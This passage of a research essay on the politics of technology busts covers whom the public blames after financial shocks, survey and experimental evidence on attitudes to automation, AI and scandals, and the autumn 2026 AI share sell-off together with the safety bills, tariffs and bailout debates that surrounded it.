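| British railways, 1845–50 | Shares fell by about two thirds | George Hudson | No major law at first; standard accounts after almost 20 years | Financing |
| American railroads, 1873 | 89 of 364 railroads bankrupt, then a long depression | Railroad companies, mostly for their rates | Some state laws before the panic and some after; a federal law after 13 years | Prices and access |
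| Electric utilities, 1931–32 | About $750 million in Insull's companies | Insull and the "power trust" | Securities law after about a year; utility law after about three | Financing and ownership, alongside new public power |
| Dot-com and telecom, 2000–02 | $8.3 trillion in share values | Executives and auditors | Sarbanes-Oxley, 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy | Financing, mainly accounting |
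| Crypto, 2021–22 | Over $2 trillion in market value; $8 billion missing at FTX | Sam Bankman-Fried | Enforcement within months; the GENIUS Act after 32 months | Stablecoins, which are both a technology and a form of finance |

One tentative pattern is that laws passed after a bust target the culprit people blame and the harm voters felt. The utility and accounting laws fit this pattern well. The Granger laws also addressed a harm voters felt, but that harm was high freight rates rather than the panic.

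Britain in the 1840s does not fit, because the public had heavy losses and someone to blame, but hardly any legislation followed. Crypto fits at first, because regulators cracked down after FTX failed. But the eventual statute gave the industry much of what it wanted and did little about the main harm FTX had caused. Coffee's theory that an industry regains its influence as public attention fades explains crypto better.

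Perhaps blame leads to a lasting law only when politicians can connect the culprit to a practice that others still follow. Roosevelt could say that other holding companies were built like Insull's, and after WorldCom, Enron's accounting did not look unique. But Hudson's fall and Bankman-Fried's conviction made it easier to believe that removing each man had solved the problem. If so, there might be less regulation after an AI company's chief executive went to prison for fraud than after several companies turned out to have used the same misleading accounting.

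This explanation comes from the same few cases, so they cannot also be used to test it. The cases are also famous, and historians remember many busts partly because important laws followed, so a fair test would include forgotten technology busts. It is also hard to tell whom the public blamed, because a law's supporters repeat one villain's name until that person seems to have been the obvious culprit all along. And the Insull collapse happened during the Great Depression, when Roosevelt would probably have passed some financial reform even without it.

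Larger samples support part of the pattern. *Corporate Scandals & Regulation* examines more than 2,000 episodes of accounting scandal, along with accounting rules, in 26 countries over more than 200 years. Scandals tended to come before new rules, and new rules before more scandals, perhaps because rules make violations easier to identify. The study is good evidence that lawmakers react to scandals, but it covers only accounting, so it cannot show whether they would regulate a technology after a financial loss.

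### Laws that followed accidents

Railway safety laws, unlike the laws on railway accounts and rates, grew out of deaths and injuries. In June 1889 part of an excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another train, killing 80 people. Within three months Parliament required signaling that keeps trains apart and brakes that stop the carriages automatically if they separate. Britain's railway inspectors had recommended these measures for years, and many companies already used them. In the United States, a long campaign over the deaths and injuries of railroad workers led Congress to require air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, two months before that year's financial panic.

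Similarly, American engineers and fire insurers agreed on a national code for safe electrical wiring in 1897, decades before Insull's collapse, because bad wiring was burning down buildings.

These examples suggest that AI safety regulation would be more likely after AI caused a visible disaster than after AI companies lost their investors' money. A cyberattack that used an AI model to stop bank payments would be closer to Armagh than to the Railway Mania. Even after such an attack, lawmakers might not act as quickly as Parliament did in 1889, because engineers then knew which brakes worked, whereas experts do not yet agree on how to test AI models.

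## Surveys and experiments on whom people blame

The cause of a layoff is harder for most people to see than the cause of a train crash or an AI-assisted attack on a bank. When machines replaced workers in the past, many people blamed trade or immigration, and they could do the same when AI replaces workers.

### Why automation escaped blame

When the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked Americans in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Politicians seldom raised the subject either. By April 2020 Donald Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528, according to *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021).

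Among about 2,650 workers in the same survey, those in occupations that computers could more easily take over were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This suggests that workers threatened by automation directed their worry at trade and immigration instead. The pattern held even for people such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little foreign competition, although some other workers may have had good reason to fear imports. The finding is only a correlation, and the estimates of automation risk predate generative AI and treated creative work as relatively safe.

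The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in her 2021 book *Winners and Losers* that opinions on trade depend more on group loyalty and fear of losing status than on people's own finances. Such opinions can change fast. In Pew surveys, Republicans and Democrats had similar and strongly positive views of free trade agreements in 2014. By 2017–18, more than two thirds of Democrats but barely a third of Republicans still had positive views. The obvious explanation is Trump's campaign against trade agreements. A popular politician could probably move opinion on AI as quickly, in either direction.

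Researchers disagree about why people blamed trade. Some think people got the cause wrong, because a factory moving abroad makes the news while machines replace workers gradually and out of sight. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that people react differently because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders and automation does not. Chaudoin and Mangini attribute the difference to many voters' desire for national economic self-sufficiency, not to confusion. Tariffs serve that aim, but limits on automation would hurt an industry in which the United States leads.

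These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If people used to miss the real cause, they are less likely to now, because employers cite AI when they announce layoffs. If blame depends on who gains, voters could blame AI once they see a particular group getting rich from it, and the heads of AI companies are wealthy and famous enough to be that group. If Chaudoin and Mangini are right, Americans will hesitate to restrict American AI but not Chinese AI. Europeans, who get much of their AI from American companies, would have less reason to hesitate.

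### What people want after reading about automation

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether telling people about automation changes what they want from government. Participants kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that they also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption. These results suggest that a lack of information does not fully explain voters' policy preferences.

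Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, similarly found that Americans who read a story about automation did not want more government intervention afterwards. They thought firms were justified in automating and did not see it as especially unfair to workers. The story made them more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

Groups can also shift in opposite directions when the average effect is zero. In surveys in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced these worries. Its effect on the policies people wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

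When people do react to the threat of automation, they may still target something other than technology. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, notes that Americans have viewed technology favorably for a decade despite worrying about jobs. Wu's experiment indicates that they respond to the threat by supporting restrictions on foreigners, in the hope of protecting wages and jobs at home.

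A larger study in Spain did find some demand for slowing technology down. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,100 people in the workforce in late 2018. Most were optimistic, and in the group that answered without any prompt, 66 percent wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology at work, while fewer than 5 percent wanted it to slow adoption down.

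People who expected technology to harm their own job prospects were more supportive of slowing it down, but no more likely than others to support higher unemployment benefits or more social spending. On a 100-point scale of support for slowing technology, the most worried scored 28 points higher than the least worried, or slightly more than one step on the five-step question.

To test whether worry was the cause, Gallego and colleagues asked a random third of the participants to think about technology and their jobs before answering the policy questions. The others either answered similar questions about trade or the environment or went straight to the policy questions. The technology questions raised support for slowing adoption, mainly among people whose characteristics suggested they were pessimistic about it. Support for benefits and social spending hardly changed.

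In September and October 2020, Chaudoin and Mangini showed 3,154 Americans an invented news article about job cuts at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Four versions of the article gave different causes for the cuts. Readers then rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, higher tariffs on imported cars, and rules limiting companies' ability to replace workers with automation.

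| Cause given in the article | Total support for the three policies, out of 300 | How readers divided their support |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs moved to another American state | About 180 | Comparison group |
| Jobs moved abroad | 9.5 points higher | More weight on tariffs and less on benefits |
| Automation developed by American firms | 2.5 points lower (unclear) | Most weight on benefits, least on limits on automation |
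| Automation developed by foreign firms | 0.6 points lower (unclear) | Less weight on benefits than for American automation |

"Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 63 percent of readers could later identify the cause given in their article, so the experiment probably understates how much the cause matters. Still, offshoring made people want more government action than an ordinary move to another state did, while automation did not.

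Chaudoin and Mangini predict that an influx of foreign technology would make economic nationalists want to limit automation in general, including domestic automation. If American companies started replacing staff with cheap Chinese models, a law against replacing workers with AI might win support from people who would have opposed it if the models were American.

The Spanish and American results seem to conflict. Worried Spaniards wanted slower technology instead of more generous benefits, while Americans who read about American automation put the most weight on benefits. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. The Spanish questions on benefits and social spending mentioned higher taxes, but the question on slowing technology mentioned no drawback, and neither did any of the three American questions. Spain also produces less automation technology than the United States,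 so on Chaudoin and Mangini's theory, Spain has less to lose by restricting that technology.

Other Spanish experiments suggest that voters do not treat automation as a special case for compensation. In *Automation versus openness* (2023), participants were no more likely to want redistribution when automation threatened jobs than when trade did, and they did not consider people who had lost jobs to automation more deserving of help.

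### Beliefs about AI

In newer studies, researchers ask about AI specifically. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports an experiment with 6,000 people that varied several features of an economic change at once. AI and globalization could both lower prices and create jobs while eliminating some existing ones, and the researchers argue that attitudes to the two have common foundations. If so, AI could provoke the kind of backlash that globalization did and industrial robots mostly did not.

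Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI affected the economy. A significant share saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. Respondents' beliefs about AI predicted whether they preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, and divided voters along existing party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

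The preference for delaying job losses resembles what Gallego and colleagues found among worried workers in Spain, so it seems to apply to AI as well as robots. It suggests support for limits on replacing workers, a form of protectionism. Neither the Spanish survey nor the General Motors experiment offered people the option of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, so neither shows whether someone angry about a lost job would also support safety tests or see them as irrelevant.

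### From anger at banks to support for rules

The closest test of whether anger at an industry leads people to demand rules comes from banking. Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that business loses influence when voters pay attention. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested part of that theory. They recruited 27,673 people in six countries in early 2020, and about 17,500 of them took part in the first experiment, which ran from February to May.

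Each participant read one news article modeled on real coverage. Some read about a scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's mistreatment of its customers, while a control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company. Participants then gave their views on six statements, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. Their combined answers gave a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for strict regulation.

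The scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, as if about one reader in nine had moved up a full point and the rest had not changed. The effect was similar whether the article quoted politicians, described a victim or explained how banks influence their regulators. A flattering article about a bank had no clear effect.

Later that year, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the experiment with different banks and scandals, using only articles that described banks' influence over government. The average effect was about half as large, at 0.06 points, and it appeared in a different set of countries.

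| Country | Early 2020 | August–October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Westpac: clear increase | Commonwealth Bank: clear increase |
| France | Société Générale: clear increase | BNP Paribas: clear increase |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank: clear increase | Wirecard: no clear effect |
| Switzerland | UBS: no clear effect | Raiffeisen: no clear effect |
| United Kingdom | Lloyds: no clear effect | RBS: clear increase |
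| United States | Wells Fargo: clear increase | Goldman Sachs: no clear effect |

Culpepper and colleagues attribute the second American result partly to the heated election campaign of September 2020. They think the Swiss results reflect the public's greater trust in banks there. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

These experiments are good evidence that news of wrongdoing increases support for regulation, at least for a short time. The effect of a single article is small, though a real scandal brings weeks of coverage. The experiments are weaker evidence about an AI bust in which nobody broke a rule, because every scandal they tested involved misconduct. The survey questions also concerned the industry's own behavior. Voters who learned that an AI company had faked its revenue might want stricter accounting rules without wanting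 safety tests for its models.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026) reports a later experiment on how people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reacted to coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made people consider the issue more important. People who came to care more about the issue were also more willing to take political action on it.

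Anger accounted for part of the change in what people wanted. The same was true of the bank scandals, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. This suggests that a scandal in which an AI company deceived people would increase support for regulation more than an equally large loss that looked like bad luck.

### The same culprit and different remedies

*Media effects revisited*, by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, studied a real scandal as it happened: the bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022. The researchers had already surveyed Americans about their politics and were waiting for such an event. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, they went back to 2,036 of the same people.

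Two thirds of these people knew about the scandal. On a five-point scale, those who knew were barely more supportive of crypto regulation than those who did not, at 3.76 compared with 3.68. But knowing about the scandal was associated with a score about 0.19 points higher among Democrats and about 0.21 points lower among Republicans.

In an Economist/YouGov poll, 70 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans thought that Sam Bankman-Fried should be convicted. But the parties disagreed about what had gone wrong. In a follow-up survey in March 2023, 41 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats blamed the moral failings of individual executives, while 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Someone who blames one dishonest man has little reason to want new rules once he is in prison.

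News coverage probably contributed to the difference. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak regulation, while right-leaning ones wrote more about morality and often mentioned Bankman-Fried's donations to Democrats. Among right-leaning people, 26 percent of those who had heard about FTX from left-leaning outlets blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12 percent of those who had heard about it from right-leaning outlets. People choose their own news, so this comparison alone cannot show that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

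Culpepper and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 968 other Americans, some of whom read an article that combined both kinds of coverage. Average support for crypto regulation rose by 0.11 points, about as much as support for bank regulation had risen in the earlier experiments. This time support rose among Republicans, by 0.23 points, but not among Democrats, perhaps because Democratic support was already at 4.18 out of 5. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that Republican opposition depended partly on which explanation people had heard.

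An AI scandal could easily divide voters in the same way, particularly if the executive at its center had given large sums to one party. Even if almost everyone blamed the company, support for a law would depend on whether people saw its conduct as typical of the industry. The history of technology busts suggests that lasting laws depend on the same perception, and the FTX surveys are separate evidence of this.

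### What polls on AI show

By 2026 people were already aware of AI without researchers bringing it up. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll by the research firm Public First in more than a dozen countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Nigeria. The most common fears included losing jobs to AI, losing human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors. Many people said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety.

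Many people now fear both that AI will take jobs and that it will get out of control, an important difference from the older research on robots. A welder in 2016 might have feared losing a job to a robot without fearing that the robot would get out of control. AI safety rules therefore have potential supporters that rules for industrial robots never had. A layoff could still shift people's attention from the fear about control to the fear about jobs.

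In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent were concerned about how much energy it needs. Neither answer amounts to blame, since people who worry about AI's energy use may still hold their utility or the government responsible for a higher power bill.

The other poll, which Gallup conducted in April and May 2025, asked 3,128 adults to choose between safety and speed. Eighty percent, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer such rules.

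The Gallup question is better than most because it mentions a downside, slower AI development. But that downside is abstract, and in 2025 few people had lost money or work because of it. During a recession, opponents of a safety law would describe the downside as lost jobs and retirement savings, and support would probably be lower. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about their personal data.

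People who support AI safety rules may disagree about what to do with a failing AI company, so we can't infer much from their support about whether voters would accept a bailout or public ownership. The fury over the 2008 bailouts is a reason to expect strong opposition to another one, whichever party proposed it.

### How well the robot studies apply to AI

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them worry about it, so voters would be unlikely to overlook it as completely as they overlooked automation in 2016. After a wave of office layoffs, AI would probably get a large share of the blame, even if interest rates or past overhiring had caused many of the losses.

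Blame after an investment bust is harder to predict. People could be angry at the executives who borrowed too much, or at the politicians who encouraged them, and still use AI every day, as they kept using the internet after the dot-com bust.

Other findings seem likely to carry over. Foreigners and immigrants remain convenient targets, and politicians can easily blame both foreigners and AI by blaming Chinese models. People will probably keep worrying more about other people's jobs than their own until layoffs reach their workplace. Workers who feel threatened still seem to prefer keeping their jobs to getting help finding new ones.

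However, the groups who feel threatened have changed. The older studies' estimates of occupational risk mostly identified people doing routine work, while generative AI also affects programmers, designers and lawyers. These people vote more often than average and know how to organize a campaign. They could get limits on replacing workers onto the agenda even in countries where factory workers never did.

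### Why popular rules often do not pass

Polls show what people prefer when asked, but rarely what they would give up for it or whether it would change their vote. Most Americans favored limiting machines to dangerous jobs in 2017, but hardly anyone had named automation as the country's main problem a year earlier, so a politician could safely ignore that majority.

The Public First poll has a similar limitation, because people who list their worries about AI might still put prices, health care or immigration first when they vote. The November 2026 elections, which the next section covers, are a better guide to priorities than questions about AI alone. The Facebook experiment increased both support for regulation and how much people cared about it, which gives some reason to think that a scandal could make the issue more important to people.

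Organized interests can also outlast public anger. Less than three years after FTX failed, crypto companies got a law they wanted. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Move Fast and Break Everything* links pro-crypto votes in Congress to money and affluence. Most voters had never cared enough about crypto to punish a member for supporting it.

Opinion can also become so settled that a scandal no longer changes it. According to Prospect's review of a 2026 book by Culpepper and Lee, the book finds that Americans are unusually certain they understand climate change well enough to have an opinion, though their views on it are not unusual. Corporate scandals therefore do little to change American opinion on climate policy. Views on AI regulation are probably less settled, since the subject is newer and Gallup found large majorities for safety rules in both parties. A scandal in the next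 year or two could still win over voters from both parties, but if the parties have already taken opposite sides, it might only confirm what each believes.

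## The AI share sell-off of autumn 2026 and the political response

The fall in AI share prices that began in October 2026 is the first large AI-related loss that can show how governments respond to one. Experiments can show only how people react to an invented story about lost jobs. By early December the fall was still much milder than the dot-com bust, and most of the political activity around it had started earlier, for other reasons.

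### From the October record to the December jobs report

The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, reached a record of 31,361 on October 6. Technology shares then fell for a month. By November 4, the day after the midterm elections, the broader Nasdaq Composite was about 7 percent below its October record.

The first steep fall came on November 5, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the Nasdaq-100's loss at 6.4 percent, or roughly $2.3 trillion. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell by 9.3 percent and its rival AMD by 17.3 percent. GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centers, lost 7.5 percent, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2 and 4 percent.

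The sell-off worsened in the week of November 16–20. The Nasdaq fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly loss since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about $7 billion more than analysts had expected, but the rally that followed faded within a day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles*, 2026). On November 19, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in the largest initial public offering ever. *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the market fell again that day on worries that the AI boom might be over.

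The Nasdaq-100 rose by more than 6 percent on November 23, but on November 25 it fell to 20 percent below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. By then the sell-off had erased more than $8.5 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's figures. Prices recovered that afternoon, and the Nasdaq Composite closed down only 0.6 percent, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Because analysts normally use closing prices to identify a bear market, the Nasdaq-100 did not clearly enter one that day.

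That week was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). On the same day, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. The comparison with 2008 is less alarming than it sounds, because November is usually a good month for shares. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) shows that the Nasdaq-100 was still up about 7 percent for the year.

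AI shares dropped again on December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets. The government published a weak jobs report the same day.

| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Distance below its October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | First steep fall | 24,315 | 12 percent |
| November 20 | End of the worst week | 22,618 | 18 percent |
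| November 25 | Nasdaq-100 briefly 20 percent below its record | 23,586 | 15 percent |
| November 27 | End of the best week in more than a year | 24,130 | 13 percent |
| December 4 | Weak jobs report and doubts about OpenAI | 24,187 | 12 percent |

American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 85,000. Unemployment still fell, to 4 percent. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), the ING economist James Knightley says this was mostly because people had left the workforce. These figures don't show that AI was replacing workers, and one month's payroll figure is unreliable on its own because the government revises it twice.

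By December 4, no major bank had failed and nobody had officially declared a recession. The absence of bank failures is more informative than the lack of a declaration after two months, because a declaration can come long after a recession begins. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

The shock was still limited to share prices. Many investors had lost money on AI, but the S&P 500 was almost 7 percent higher than at the start of the year, and voters had no wave of job losses to blame on the technology.

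### Debt and bank exposure

The Federal Reserve published its half-yearly review of financial stability on November 13, between the first steep fall and the second. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and funds involved in the AI boom, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The banks would probably lose much less than this, because the total includes loans to big technology firms and electricity utilities, most of which could repay their debts even if AI earned much less than investors hope.

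樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* that by October 2026 companies had issued over $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. The Fed also found that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that borrowers pledge as collateral. If demand for computing collapsed, chip makers would lose sales and have to pay on these guarantees at the same time.

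Infrastructure debt, guarantees and leases that have not yet started could together exceed $3 trillion, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The Fed thought large technology companies might absorb the losses of smaller partners and protect the rest of the financial system, or might turn out to be far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest.

Banks were well protected, with capital close to record highs, although hedge funds had borrowed more relative to their own money than at any time since the data began in 2013. The report supports Jason Furman's view that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, but it also shows that banks had more at stake than the private credit figures alone suggested.

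The Fed also asked people in finance and research which risks worried them, and 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent in the May survey. They answered in September and October, before the election and the steep falls, so they were not reacting to their November losses.

The European Central Bank had similar concerns. In May it warned that euro-area investors were becoming more exposed to AI through private credit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. The bank's November review, which Croucher summarizes, found that most American hyperscalers now spend more cash than they bring in, and cited forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The bank thinks creditors could lose money on overbuilt data centers even if AI transforms the economy.

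### Why AI shares fell

The technology analyst Dan Ives blamed the sell-off on a "perfect storm" that included the elections, opposition to data centers, trouble at Nvidia and the prospect of higher interest rates. The causes matter for policy because each suggests a different culprit.

Most of the profit that investors expect from AI lies years ahead, and higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. In late November the yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5 percent. The Fed had left its main rate unchanged in October, but two of its twelve voting officials wanted an immediate increase, and almost all participants thought one would probably be appropriate in December. High rates help explain why AI shares were vulnerable, but not why they fell on particular days. Bond yields fell on November 5 and December 4, yet AI shares dropped on both days. The Associated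 Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell on December 4, which would be odd if interest rates had been the main problem.

Doubts about the return on AI spending fit the pattern of losses better, because shares in chip makers, power suppliers and companies that rent out chips fell together. Third-quarter results showed that spending on AI had pushed the cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon below zero. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost 20 percent below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). But the hyperscalers' profits had broadly met expectations, so investors were mostly reacting to what might happen later.

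Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent in their worst week and rose 31 percent on the day he returned. This leadership crisis clearly made the sell-off more violent, but it cannot have started it, because the fall of November 5 came before the resignation. Nvidia also accounts for only about 23 percent of the Nasdaq-100's decline up to November 25.

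The elections are the most interesting suspected cause because they would make politics partly responsible for the shock. Stanciuc connects the November 5 fall with votes for limits on data centers. Several candidates who opposed new data centers had won, and 凤凰网 reports concern that new regulation could restrict spending on AI. Chip makers would then sell fewer chips, which would give investors a reason to sell chip shares before any law passed.

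The timing raises some doubt about whether fear of regulation after the midterm elections caused the sell-off. On November 4, when the main results were already known, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose by 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. Investors may have needed another day to notice the local votes on data centers, or commentators may have picked the election as a convenient explanation afterwards. Fear of regulation was probably one cause among several, and nobody has measured its effect.

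Even a modest effect would complicate later research. Suppose a study finds that countries where AI shares fell further later passed more AI rules. The losses might have led to the rules, but investors might also have sold because they expected the rules. The studies of Hungarian borrowers and German banks avoided this problem by using loans and bank branches that predated the crisis. Share prices are much less suitable because they change as soon as investors expect a law.

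The industry can also use the election story to argue for looser rules. If data centers lose money, companies can blame the voters and officials who restricted construction rather than their own overbuilding.

### Safety proposals

Several measures that governments took or proposed in 2026 look like responses to the sell-off if one ignores their dates.

| Measure | Closest outcome | Status in early December 2026 | Did it predate the sell-off? |
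|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety-oriented regulation | Enacted; duties begin between January 2026 and 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord with AI companies | Safety-oriented, but voluntary | Signed September 29; first deadline December 31 | Yes |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Safety-oriented regulation | None is law | Probably not in their current form, but the concerns behind them are older |
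| New American tariff proposals | Protectionism | Proposed by November 25 | No, but they continue an older policy |
| Trump's interest in government stakes | Government stakes, short of nationalization | Intel stake agreed in August 2025 | Yes |
| Waters–Casar resolution | Opposition to bailouts | Introduced October 29 | It came after the record but before the steep falls |
| Local limits on data centers | None of the four | Voters backed limits on November 3 | The campaigns did |
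| EU amendment delaying AI duties | Deregulation, but before a shock | In force since July 27 | Yes |

The strongest proposals in Congress would all regulate frontier AI directly. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

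The bills differ in how much they would require before a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

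The content of these proposals is better evidence of where they came from than their timing is. Their main provisions deal with dangerous models, and none would protect shareholders or limit borrowing for data centers. A law written in response to falling share prices would more likely resemble Sarbanes-Oxley.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even harder to attribute to the sell-off, because Trump and the companies signed it a week before the Nasdaq-100's record. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to block a release.

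State laws already impose some binding duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

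All of these state laws were in place before the sell-off, so the number of safety duties in force would have clearly increased between 2025 and 2028 even if the market had never fallen.

Trump's public position does not suggest the losses made him more willing to regulate. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, in the worst week for AI shares, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These remarks are weak evidence and could reflect his audience as much as the market.

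### Tariffs, stakes and bailouts

The Trump administration proposed new tariffs while AI shares were falling, Betz (2026) reports in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*. The tariffs are protectionist and came after the sell-off had begun, but there is little reason to think the sell-off caused them. Trump had raised tariffs in 2025, when the economy was growing, and the new plans targeted major trading partners. ABC News lists the plans among investors' worries that day. The administration's tariff on AI chips also predates the record.

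The Nvidia affair could still lead to a more specific form of protection. On December 3, senators questioned Huang about how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China. Tighter controls on chip exports would be a likely result, and supporters could present them as a national security measure. But the controls would also reduce the sales of a company whose shares had just fallen sharply, so they would not make much sense as economic relief.

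After the government agreed to take a stake in Intel in August 2025, Trump wrote that he would make such deals "all day long". Senator Bernie Sanders also supported the stake, arguing that taxpayers should get something in return for subsidies. Support from both the left and the right could make a government stake in a struggling AI company easier to defend. However, the accord and the main safety bills rely on audits and rules rather than ownership.

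The president has shown that he can influence a company without owning it. The Brussels Times reports that Trump personally intervened at Nvidia during a market scare, and he claimed credit for Huang's return. The intervention transferred no shares and gave the public no continuing control.

The clearest political response to a possible AI crash is opposition to a bailout. On October 29, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution opposing any bailout of companies or executives hurt by the collapse of an AI bubble. Eleven other Democrats joined them. The resolution calls for federal help to go to workers, retirees and low-income communities instead, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026). It would not bind a later Congress, and none of its original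 sponsors were Republicans.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had taken the same position in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop borrowing for AI infrastructure and then withdrew the remark. Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", arguing that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of one that failed.

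Politicians risk little by making this promise while no important company is failing. In the war of attrition model, the promise signals to shareholders and lenders that taxpayers intend to hold out, which might persuade some lenders to lend less. But lenders remember how quickly the House changed its mind about the bank bailout in 2008, and may doubt that a resolution would survive a panic.

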